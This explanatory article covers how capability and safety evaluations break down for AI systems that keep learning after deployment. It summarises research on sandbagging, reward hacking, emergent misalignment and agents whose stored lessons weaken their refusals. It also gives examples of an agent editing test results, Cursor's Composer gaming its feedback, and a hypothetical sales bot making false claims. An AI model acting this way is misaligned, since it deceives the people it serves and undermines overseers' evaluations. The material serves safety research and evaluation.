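# Evaluating the capabilities of AI models that keep learning after deployment

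## Learning after release and how capabilities are normally tested

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers and government institutes run these tests mainly to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems. The tests rely on the assumption that the model tested is the one people will use. Continual learning undermines that assumption. The term means persistent change in a deployed system's behaviour that comes from the system's own experience, without a new release by the developer.

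The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of events as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer then stops adjusting the weights, evaluators test the fixed model, and the developer releases it to users, whose conversations don't change the weights. Companies do collect feedback from those conversations and train on it, but this produces a separate version, which evaluators test before it replaces the old one.

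Freezing a model guarantees that the released model is the same one that evaluators tested. A finding about it stays true until the next version comes out, and anyone who doubts the finding can test the same model again. The tests can still miss problems, because a frozen model can misbehave on inputs that no evaluator thought of. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) divides the guarantee that the model stays the same into two properties. Temporal invariance means that a given question has the same range of likely answers next month as today, and user invariance means that it has the same range for every customer.

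The Oxford piece uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what pre-release testing misses when a model keeps learning. Evaluators find before release that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has only limited ability to exploit known software flaws. If its weights are frozen, these findings stay accurate for as long as that version is on sale. But if the weights shift a little whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, by month six CodeBot runs on weights that no evaluator has examined.

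### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning by where the learned material sits.

In-context learning happens inside the context window, the text that a model works from during one session. If a user mentions early in a chat that she is vegetarian, the model leaves meat out of the recipes it suggests later in that chat. When she opens a new chat, the model no longer has that information.

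Storage-based learning gives a system an external store that it can write to and then read from in later sessions. ChatGPT's memory feature works this way, so a user who asks for vegetarian recipes still gets them the next week. A coding agent also learns this way when it keeps a file of notes on how a project's tests run and reads the file each morning.

Parameter-based learning changes the model's weights. After enough corrections from one team, CodeBot would follow the team's naming conventions even without a note about them in its context or memory. Chat products already rely on context windows and memory stores, but changing the weights of general-purpose models after release is still mostly a research subject.

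A single system can combine these mechanisms. It can also learn separately for each user, which leaves an evaluator with thousands of diverging systems, or pool all users' experience in one shared store or set of weights, which leaves one system that changes over time.

The definition excludes fine-tuning that a user orders, meaning extra training on data the user has picked, and new releases by the developer. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave both out because they are one-off events without continuous, autonomous adaptation. Somebody also decides on each of them at a known moment, which is an obvious time to run a new test, while continual learning has no such moment.

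Definitions of learning after release vary. Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, counts only weight changes in a piece for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He argues that a memory is something the model looks up, and that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts updates to both the weights and the persistent state of the harness, the software around the model. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) uses the same three locations as Pacchiardi and colleagues and describes capability as moving outward from the weights to external memory and then to the context window. The broad definition is more useful for testing, because dangerous help is no safer when it comes from a notes file. Barez's argument is better read as being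 about how easily an operator can undo a change.

A fuller memory store doesn't prove that a system has learned anything, since an agent may keep a perfect record of past work and never retrieve it at the right time. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls for evidence in later behaviour. A gain should last through delay and interference, be revisable when the world changes, and carry over to tasks the system has not seen. To find out whether a gain depends on the context, stored records or weights, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied systems, suggests clearing the context, removing stored records or restoring earlier weights, and checking after each step whether the improvement survives. If CodeBot still uses the team's conventions in a fresh session with its notes deleted, the conventions must be stored in its weights.

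### The state of a learning system

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this formally. The internal state of the system after turn t of session s is z(s,t). It includes whatever the system carries with it: earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, weights and settings. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output from the probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x), where the dot stands for any possible output. An update rule then computes the next state from the old state, the input, the output and any feedback from the environment.

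A frozen system has no working update rule, so its state remains z(0,0), the state at release, for every s and t. Its outputs therefore depend only on x.

Suppose an evaluator asks a system the same question on release day and again in session 40. If the system is frozen, both answers come from the same distribution. Their wording may differ by chance, but the evaluator can average this out by asking many times. If the system learns between sessions, the later answer comes from a different distribution, which the evaluator can't measure by repeating the question on release day.

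"Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday use. A chatbot with fixed weights stops being frozen at the second turn of a conversation, because its state now includes the first turn. The frozen CodeBot in the Oxford example would count as a continual learner if someone gave it a notes file.

Evaluators must also choose what to count as the thing being tested. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model by its architecture and weights, and treat all the software around it as background conditions of the test. Under that convention, adding a memory changes the test conditions but not the model, while any weight update produces a different model. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) instead tests the whole system, which includes the model and whatever learning mechanism it has. This convention is more practical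 for a system that keeps learning, because users interact with the whole system. A snapshot is therefore a saved copy of a system's weights and stored memory at one moment. An evaluator can switch off the update rule and test a snapshot like an ordinary released model, but the result applies only to that snapshot.

### Capability, propensity and goal

The full state is far too large to evaluate directly, and most of it doesn't correspond to any recognisable behaviour, so evaluators use coarser descriptions of it.

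A capability is what a system can do if it tries. Harding and Sharadin defend a version of this definition, on which a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks and take no position on whether models are agents. A propensity is what a system tends to do under given conditions, such as refusing certain requests or being honest about its mistakes. CodeBot's refusal to write malware is a propensity, while its capability depends on whether it could write working malware if it did not refuse.

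The border between capability and propensity is disputed. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, acknowledges that it has no precise way to tell them apart. One difficulty is that a low score can reflect a lack of either. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate. It will do badly on persuasion tasks, and the score alone won't show why. The paper also criticises existing propensity tests for often confusing propensity with capability or refusal.

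Their own proposal puts both into one formula. The standard model of test performance gives the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the question, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best; a very cautious system takes the sure $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. For such questions Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace the single difficulty b with an interval from b₁ to b₂ and write the chance of success as

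A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ now measures the propensity and A rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If b₂ goes to infinity, the last factor and A both go to 1, and the formula for ability is left over. In this mathematics, a capability is a propensity of which a system cannot have too much.

That doesn't settle individual cases. In practice, evaluators give the model better instructions, better tools or some training and see whether it can then do the task. If rewording the request is enough to make CodeBot produce an exploit, CodeBot already had the capability. Success after training is more ambiguous, because training can also teach a skill the model lacked.

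Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish both from factual knowledge, such as a password in the system's memory, and from affordances, the tools and permissions that a particular deployment provides. A change in either can let a system do something new while its skills stay the same. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers consider propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

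A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour consistently works towards across situations. This definition leaves open whether the system experiences anything. Goals differ from propensities in what the system does when it meets an obstacle. If CodeBot habitually deletes failing tests, that is a propensity. If an engineer blocks the deletion, and CodeBot then edits the test results and later rewrites the script that reports them, making the tests appear to pass begins to look like a goal. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues for studying AI agents in roughly this way, by observing what they do, changing their surroundings and interpreting the response, instead of scoring only the final result.

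### The four steps of a capability evaluation

Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The example below, with invented details, shows them for one of the questions about CodeBot, whether it could help an attacker exploit known software flaws.

1. Specify a risk metric, a quantity that stands for the harm. The evaluators might choose the number of working exploits that a criminal with an ordinary account could obtain from CodeBot in a month.
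2. Construct a proxy task. Nobody can run the real thing, so the evaluators assemble 40 practice programs with known flaws and ask CodeBot to break into them.
3. Elicit the capability. Elicitation means prompting, tool-building or training that aims to bring out a model's best performance on the task. The evaluators try many phrasings, give CodeBot a debugger, allow it repeated attempts and perhaps fine-tune it on similar problems.
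4. Extrapolate from the proxy to the risk metric. If CodeBot, with all this help, breaks three of the easiest programs and none of the others, the evaluators may argue that a less skilled criminal would get very little out of it against real targets.

The result is supposed to be an upper bound on what the model can do in real use. An underestimate can put a dangerous system on the market, while an overestimate leads the developer to take some unnecessary precautions, so elicitation is the most important part of the test. The European code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match what potential misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples, including extra computing time, tools, fine-tuning and prompt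 engineering.

Redwood Research distinguishes the ingenuity of human users from the model's own behaviour, both of which elicitation has to bound. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, can stand in for the users, and a hundred full-time contractors probably outdo any lone terrorist. The model's behaviour matters because inputs in real use may unlock performance that the test inputs did not. Redwood considers this harder to assess and limits its argument to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. For deployments that change, it relies instead on forecasting and on repeating the evaluation at intervals.

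A continually learning system is non-stationary by design. In the notation above, the proxy task and the elicitation measure what the system can do in state z(0,0), but the risk depends on the states that users will meet later. The fourth step therefore requires extrapolating from the tested state to states that do not exist yet, in addition to the usual extrapolation from practice programs to real targets. A safety margin can cover the added uncertainty only if someone can estimate how far the state is likely to move.

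Current testing makes little allowance for learning after release. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, developers test the snapshot they intend to release, along with fine-tuned variants and "pre-mitigation" versions that lack some of the safety training. An important variant is the helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and which evaluators use to measure capability. Evaluators can see a refusal in a transcript, but sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a capability evaluation, looks the same as inability.

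*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is a shortfall relative to a model's capability, which may be unknown. Its experiments therefore test for a tendency to sandbag rather than trying to prove that a model sandbagged on a particular test. A prompt tells the model that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would get it modified, and that it should covertly underperform on such tests. In one condition, a note then says that the model has answered ten questions correctly and that models with more than ten go through capability removal. In the other condition, the question comes without the note. A difference between the conditions would reveal a tendency to sandbag. Because the prompt itself calls for underperformance, the experiment can show little about how often models would sandbag unprompted.

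Continual learning makes the unknown capability harder to determine, because an old measurement no longer serves as a reference. Suppose CodeBot breaks three practice programs in March and three again in September. It may have learned nothing relevant in between, or it may have learned a lot that the September test failed to bring out. The evaluator has to work out what the system can do now and how to tell whether it held something back.

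## How a released system gains new capabilities

Storage-based learning can make a system more capable without changing its weights. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a memory that works this way, and CodeBot could use the same design.

1. CodeBot tries to repair a program, and the tests keep failing. After many attempts it discovers that the tests only run if it starts a certain database first.
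2. When the task ends, the software stores a summary of the problem, the solution and the reasoning, along with the tools CodeBot used and whether it succeeded. It also converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A new task arrives a week later. The software converts the new problem description into an embedding too, and looks for the stored notes whose numbers are closest, giving priority to notes from the same series of tasks.
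4. The software puts the best matches at the top of CodeBot's prompt, up to a length limit. CodeBot reads about the database and starts it before doing anything else.

The note in this example mainly saves time, but a note can also hold a procedure. If CodeBot managed to exploit some type of software flaw once in fifty attempts and wrote down the steps, it might then succeed nearly every time. A test at release would have shown a success rate of about 2%.

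### Writing the lesson into the weights

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a parameter-based method called SEAL, which they developed at MIT. The model produces a "self-edit", a piece of text that determines how its own weights will change. If θ stands for the current weights and SE for the self-edit, the new weights are

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the training text. This is the inner loop. An outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. A self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the updated model does better on a test and 0 otherwise.

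Zweiger and colleagues tried this on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here the self-edit is a list of settings in which the model chooses what extra practice examples to create, for instance by rotating or flipping the grids, and how fast and how long to train on them. The software carries out the training, and the updated model attempts the new grid.

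The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small one. During training, it wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 puzzles, and the outer loop reinforced those that led to a correct answer. The researchers then tested it on 8 new puzzles, with 5 self-edits per puzzle. Of these 40 attempts, 29 (72.5%) produced a correct answer. Self-edits from the same model without the reinforcement learning succeeded 20% of the time, and showing the model the examples without updating its weights never produced a correct answer.

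The test is too small to show much more than that the method can work. Zweiger and colleagues also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best human-designed training settings, which is why those settings score 100%. Every attempt began from the same weights, so no learning carried over from one puzzle to the next.

In a separate experiment, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, read a passage, wrote notes on its implications and trained on them. It then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Training on the raw passage alone barely raised its score, from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on its own notes as well raised the score to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning improved the notes, the model scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

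SEAL is still a long way from a system that redesigns itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model, but in both SEAL and the follow-up the model only supplies training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. SEAL also needs a test for every passage to compute rewards, and users don't normally supply one. Each reward takes 30 to 45 seconds to compute because the software has to fine-tune and test a whole model.

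### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a neural network on new material can destroy what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* traces the work on it back to 1989. It happens because the same weights contribute to many skills, and training changes them to reduce the error on the new examples without checking whether the old skills still work.

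Zweiger and colleagues tested for forgetting by giving their model a series of passages, updating its weights after each one, and asking again about all the earlier passages. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, although the model didn't collapse. The researchers had added no protection against forgetting, so the result is a baseline, and the method may be able to do better.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a standard way to put a number on the loss. Suppose a system learns K tasks in order, and let R(i,k) be its accuracy on task k after it has finished learning task i. Backward transfer is

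BWT = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ [R(K,k) − R(k,k)], with the sum running from k = 1 to K − 1.

For every task except the last, backward transfer is the system's accuracy after learning all the tasks minus its accuracy just after learning that task. A negative value means that the system forgot. For example, if CodeBot scores 80% on Python right after learning it and 65% after also learning Rust, its backward transfer is −15 percentage points.

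The usual protection against forgetting is to mix old training data in with the new. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, compares LoRA to sticking notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. It adds that forgetting may get worse as language models get larger.

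This helps explain why developers update weights in large, infrequent batches. A bad update can damage skills that nobody re-tested, and every customer then gets the damaged model. Transformer also warns that hostile users could teach a model to be racist if it updated on every piece of feedback, and that enough updates from well-meaning users would probably erode its original training. This could weaken the model's refusals and other safety behaviour as well as its skills.

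Cost is another obstacle. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on weight-based learning, notes that providers save money by processing many users' requests together on one set of weights. They would lose much of that saving if each user had different weights.

### Products that learn from their users

At least one company does retrain a commercial product on live feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights, tests the result for loss of coding performance and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions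 a day. It had earlier used the technique on Tab, another of its models.

Cursor reports that, in its own comparison between groups of users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest, and they don't show whether Composer became more capable or only better suited to its users' preferences. The training also produced some unwanted behavior. At one stage, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples instead of giving them a negative reward.

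Strictly, this isn't continual learning as defined here, because Cursor releases every version itself. In practice the difference is small, since an outside evaluation that takes a week would finish about thirty versions late if Cursor kept up its fastest pace. Jackson and colleagues describe checks for regressions but mention no tests for dangerous capabilities.

Composer programs nearly as well as the leading models. Cursor built version 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 when those models ran at lower reasoning settings.

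The weights of the leading general-purpose models appear to stay fixed between releases. Transformer wrote in January 2026 that developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found no frontier model that learns by updating its weights. In August, *Coasean economics of agent swarms* still described agents' continual learning in terms of text files and the software that inserts them into the context, and treated nightly weight updates as a vision for the future. Nothing public suggests this had changed by late November, though a developer could run a model that updates its weights after deployment without announcing it.

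Research has moved faster than products. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that learns while people use it through an ordinary chat interface. The prototype saves each conversation with a score in a buffer. A second process repeatedly trains a LoRA adapter on conversations from the buffer and loads it into the running model. Each conversation stays available for several updates so the model can learn more from it, but training became unstable when the researchers kept conversations for too long.

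One test of CLaaS used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had to obey complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The defender succeeded 27.2% of the time before learning, 24.1% with examples from earlier conversations in its context, and 75.2% with the best of three weight-update methods. The weight updates also caused about half as much forgetting. Keeping to instructions under pressure is closer to a propensity than a capability, but the same system could train either.

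In November 2026 researchers reported models that edit weights directly, without training. In the experiment described by The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-weight model changed some of its own weights and, at best, raised its score on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gains did not accumulate, because each session started from the original weights. Earlier that month another group reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* explains that Astra did this by fixing a known bug, so much of the increase may reflect ability that the bug had been hiding. Neither experiment involved a product that learns from its users.

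### Measuring learning gain

A system that does well after six months of use may do so because of what it learned or because it was already good at release. Learning gain is the part of a score that comes from experience after release. To isolate it, an evaluator needs a control that lacks that experience.

*Continual Learning Bench* makes this comparison. It has six tasks, ranging from disease forecasting to poker, each a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under unhelpful names. For instance, a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of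 what the system has learned becomes wrong.

Every system does each task twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain on a problem is the first reward minus the second. To compare tasks with different scales, the benchmark divides the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without).

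Suppose CodeBot needs 12 of the 15 queries without memory of earlier questions, for a reward of 0.2, and 6 with it, for a reward of 0.6. If the maximum reward is 1, its normalised gain is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

The simplest system tested in *Continual Learning Bench* keeps the full history in its context. A notepad system rewrites its own notes at every turn, while Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons that it edits after each problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps one long conversation and condenses it as it grows. The table gives some of the benchmark's results, with 95% confidence intervals.

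| Model | Memory | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
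| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Elaborate memory software seems to have brought no reliable advantage over plain in-context learning on this benchmark. The benchmark's developers go further and conclude that in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. It did achieve the best overall score and win most comparisons between methods on the same model, but Mem0 tied with the full history on GPT-5.4, and the notepad scored slightly higher on Gemini. Some memory systems did harm because they stored false generalisations and kept them after feedback had contradicted them.

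A large gain doesn't necessarily mean high skill. Mem0 and the full history have almost the same gain on GPT-5.4, but Mem0's total reward is lower because it scores lower without memories. On the database task, much of the gain comes from the version without memory often scoring zero. Someone worried about misuse needs to know both what the system can eventually do and how much of that came from experience.

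The benchmark included no systems that update their weights, its sequences contain only tens of problems, and its tests predate the strongest current models. *Continual Learning Exam* is newer and includes Claude Opus 5. Each of its tasks has five levels that build on one another, and the systems kept their memory while their weights stayed fixed. Opus 5, running in Claude Code, passed the most levels, 47.7%. But the exam mainly compares one attempt per level with a second attempt after feedback, which raised the median system's completion rate by 5.3 percentage points. That increase can't be attributed to learning because the comparison has no control without memory.

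### Memory or weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares the two routes on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. It covers eight methods, and the best one depended on how the world changed.

When the model learned three unrelated subjects in sequence, methods that rewrote its instructions produced quick gains but also lost them quickly. One of these methods, GEPA, gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology. SDFT, which updates the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, was the only method to finish at or above the starting score in all three subjects.

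The results were different for facts that had changed on Wikipedia. GEPA picked up the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, because pulling the model towards its old beliefs corrupted them. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, learned some of the changes without that damage, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the rewards were mostly noise.

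Both routes helped models carry out chains of actions in an email program. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning took the 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.0%, but it used recordings of a stronger agent's successes, so this was more like teaching than learning from experience.

These results, like those from CLaaS, favour weight updates more than *Continual Learning Bench* would suggest. A plausible reason is that these experiments used small models, which are much worse than large ones at using what is in their context and so may have had little to gain from it. None of these studies compares the two routes on a frontier model, so the dispute over which will matter more rests largely on argument.

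*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, sets out the case for long contexts before arguing against it. New employees often need six months to become useful. If six months of work fitted into a context window, a model could learn the job without changing its weights. Context windows have grown quickly, and models keep getting better at using them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a model with good enough notes may not need to learn as people do, just as aeroplanes do not need to flap their wings to fly.

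The essay on Patel's website replies that a store of raw context can't keep growing with every user and every month. People compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. Developers also can't build practice environments for winning a court case or running a business, so a model has to learn such things from scarce real experience, which is lost unless it is stored in the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while weight updates could form new ones.

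The storage objection is strong for a single model meant to learn from millions of users, but weaker for an assistant that serves one team. The disagreement depends mainly on the claim about new concepts, which nobody has settled. An experiment by Google researchers gives that claim some support. They had a model learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of the first language when it learned the second. When the researchers replaced some of its fixed layers with layers whose weights update at different speeds as the model reads, it kept nearly all of the first. However, the model had only 8 billion weights, and better retention doesn't show that it learned a new concept.

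## How the same updates can change a system's goals

A single update can change both what a learning system can do and what it works towards. Whether the system stores a lesson in a notes file or in its weights, it keeps the behaviour that led up to a success. That behaviour usually includes some skill, but it can also include a disposition, such as a habit of cutting corners or a consistent tendency to pursue whatever result earned the reward.

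Suppose a shop deploys an agent, SalesBot, that learns from which of its conversations end in a purchase. One customer hesitates over a pair of headphones. SalesBot infers that she is worried about battery life, addresses that worry well, and falsely adds that the headphones are waterproof. She buys them. The next update makes SalesBot more likely to repeat everything it did in that conversation: spotting the worry, answering it clearly, making the false claim, and producing any reasoning that came before these steps, such as a line about closing the sale before she leaves.

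At first, SalesBot's behaviour is equally consistent with helping people find products that suit them and with getting people to buy. These goals conflict when a customer would do better to buy nothing. In those cases a sale earns a reward and honest advice does not, so over thousands of conversations the updates favour the pursuit of sales. The same conversations also made SalesBot more persuasive, so no saved version has its full selling skill without the tendency to pursue sales.

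El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a simplified version of this experiment. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between pairs of pitches. The simpler of two training methods minimised

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m | a)],

where a is the product description, m is the pitch that most customers preferred together with the reasoning that led to it, π_θ(m | a) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that text, and E is the average over products. Minimising L makes the winning text more likely, and the formula treats a persuasive phrase and a false statement alike. The other method also trained the models to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

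With the simpler method, the trained Llama's pitches beat the untrained Llama's 56.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. With the other method, the win rate was 55.9% and misrepresentation rose to 2.60%. The paper's abstract pairs the larger sales gain with the larger rise in misrepresentation, although the two figures come from different methods. Human readers also preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

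Qwen hardly improved at selling, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%. Dishonesty therefore did not rise in proportion to skill, and both effects on sales pitches were small. When the models wrote social media posts instead, Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

### Training data the developer did not choose

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 sequence called "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", describes three ways a system's goals could change after release. The system may learn from data its developer did not choose, reflect on its values and reorganise them, or pick up goals from other running copies of the model.

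Before release, developers can shape the training data by removing tasks that reward bad behaviour and adding examples that keep the model aligned, meaning that it acts as they intend. After release, the tasks come from the model's job. The post treats deployment as an extra training phase that rewards doing well at that job, and it compares the likely effects to the ways jobs change people. Lawyers who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become more manipulative. Jobs that last for weeks may also favour systems that plan towards distant outcomes. However, many jobs reward honest work, and a system can't drift far if its updates can only change it a little.

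Cursor's Composer shows that a commercial product can learn to game live feedback. Besides the broken tool calls described earlier, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulated test, since people who need working code will complain. But users can only report failures they notice, so a customer who never gets her headphones wet won't report SalesBot's false claim about them.

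Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on insecure code and found that they sometimes gave harmful replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other kinds of data produce it too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

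Training data that looks good can still cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most up-voted ones caused some. They also trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how large each weight change is. No schedule they tried let the model learn the advice equally well with much less misalignment elsewhere. In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data more closely.

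This doesn't necessarily mean the model acquired a new goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that the change may be partly due to catastrophic forgetting of the safety training, which lets older patterns return.

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately chose harmful data, whereas a deployed system learns from its own successes. Reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a reward, is closer to that situation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this result with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). All four models learned to cheat in most runs when they were told which cheats were available and instructed not to use them.

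The broader misalignment was much less consistent. Among the worst models in that experiment, overall misalignment scores ranged from 4.0% to 6.4%. In another version, the models learned about the cheats from synthetic documents. One small model in that version reached 12.8%, largely because it misbehaved 65% of the time in a test called Frame Colleague. When the researchers combined the two versions, the largest model became less misaligned. Reward hacking can therefore cause broader misalignment, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

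### Agents that become less cautious with experience

Experience with only harmless tasks can still make a system less cautious. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents do ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household and store the lessons in memory. They then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many succeeded. The weights of the seven underlying models stayed fixed.

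Long prompts can themselves change a model's behaviour, so for five of the models the researchers added a control that replaced the retrieved lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART, a test for web agents.

| Model | Before learning | With learned lessons | Same length, no lessons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
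| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control is strong evidence that the lessons caused the change. Most of the lessons described how to get something done, and few included a reason to stop. When the agents could also store memories of refusing harmful requests, they became safer but started refusing harmless requests too.

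Zhao and colleagues also examined cases in which a retrieved lesson turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the lesson had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously failed. These made up 38.9% of the safe-to-unsafe cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household test. An apparent loss of caution can therefore be partly a gain in capability.

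*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through three rounds of software repair problems and summarised the strategies it had used. With those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Its rate of successful harmful responses rose only from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused did not result in working harmful code. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained their own weights on coding problems they had made up, and safety declined in all of them.

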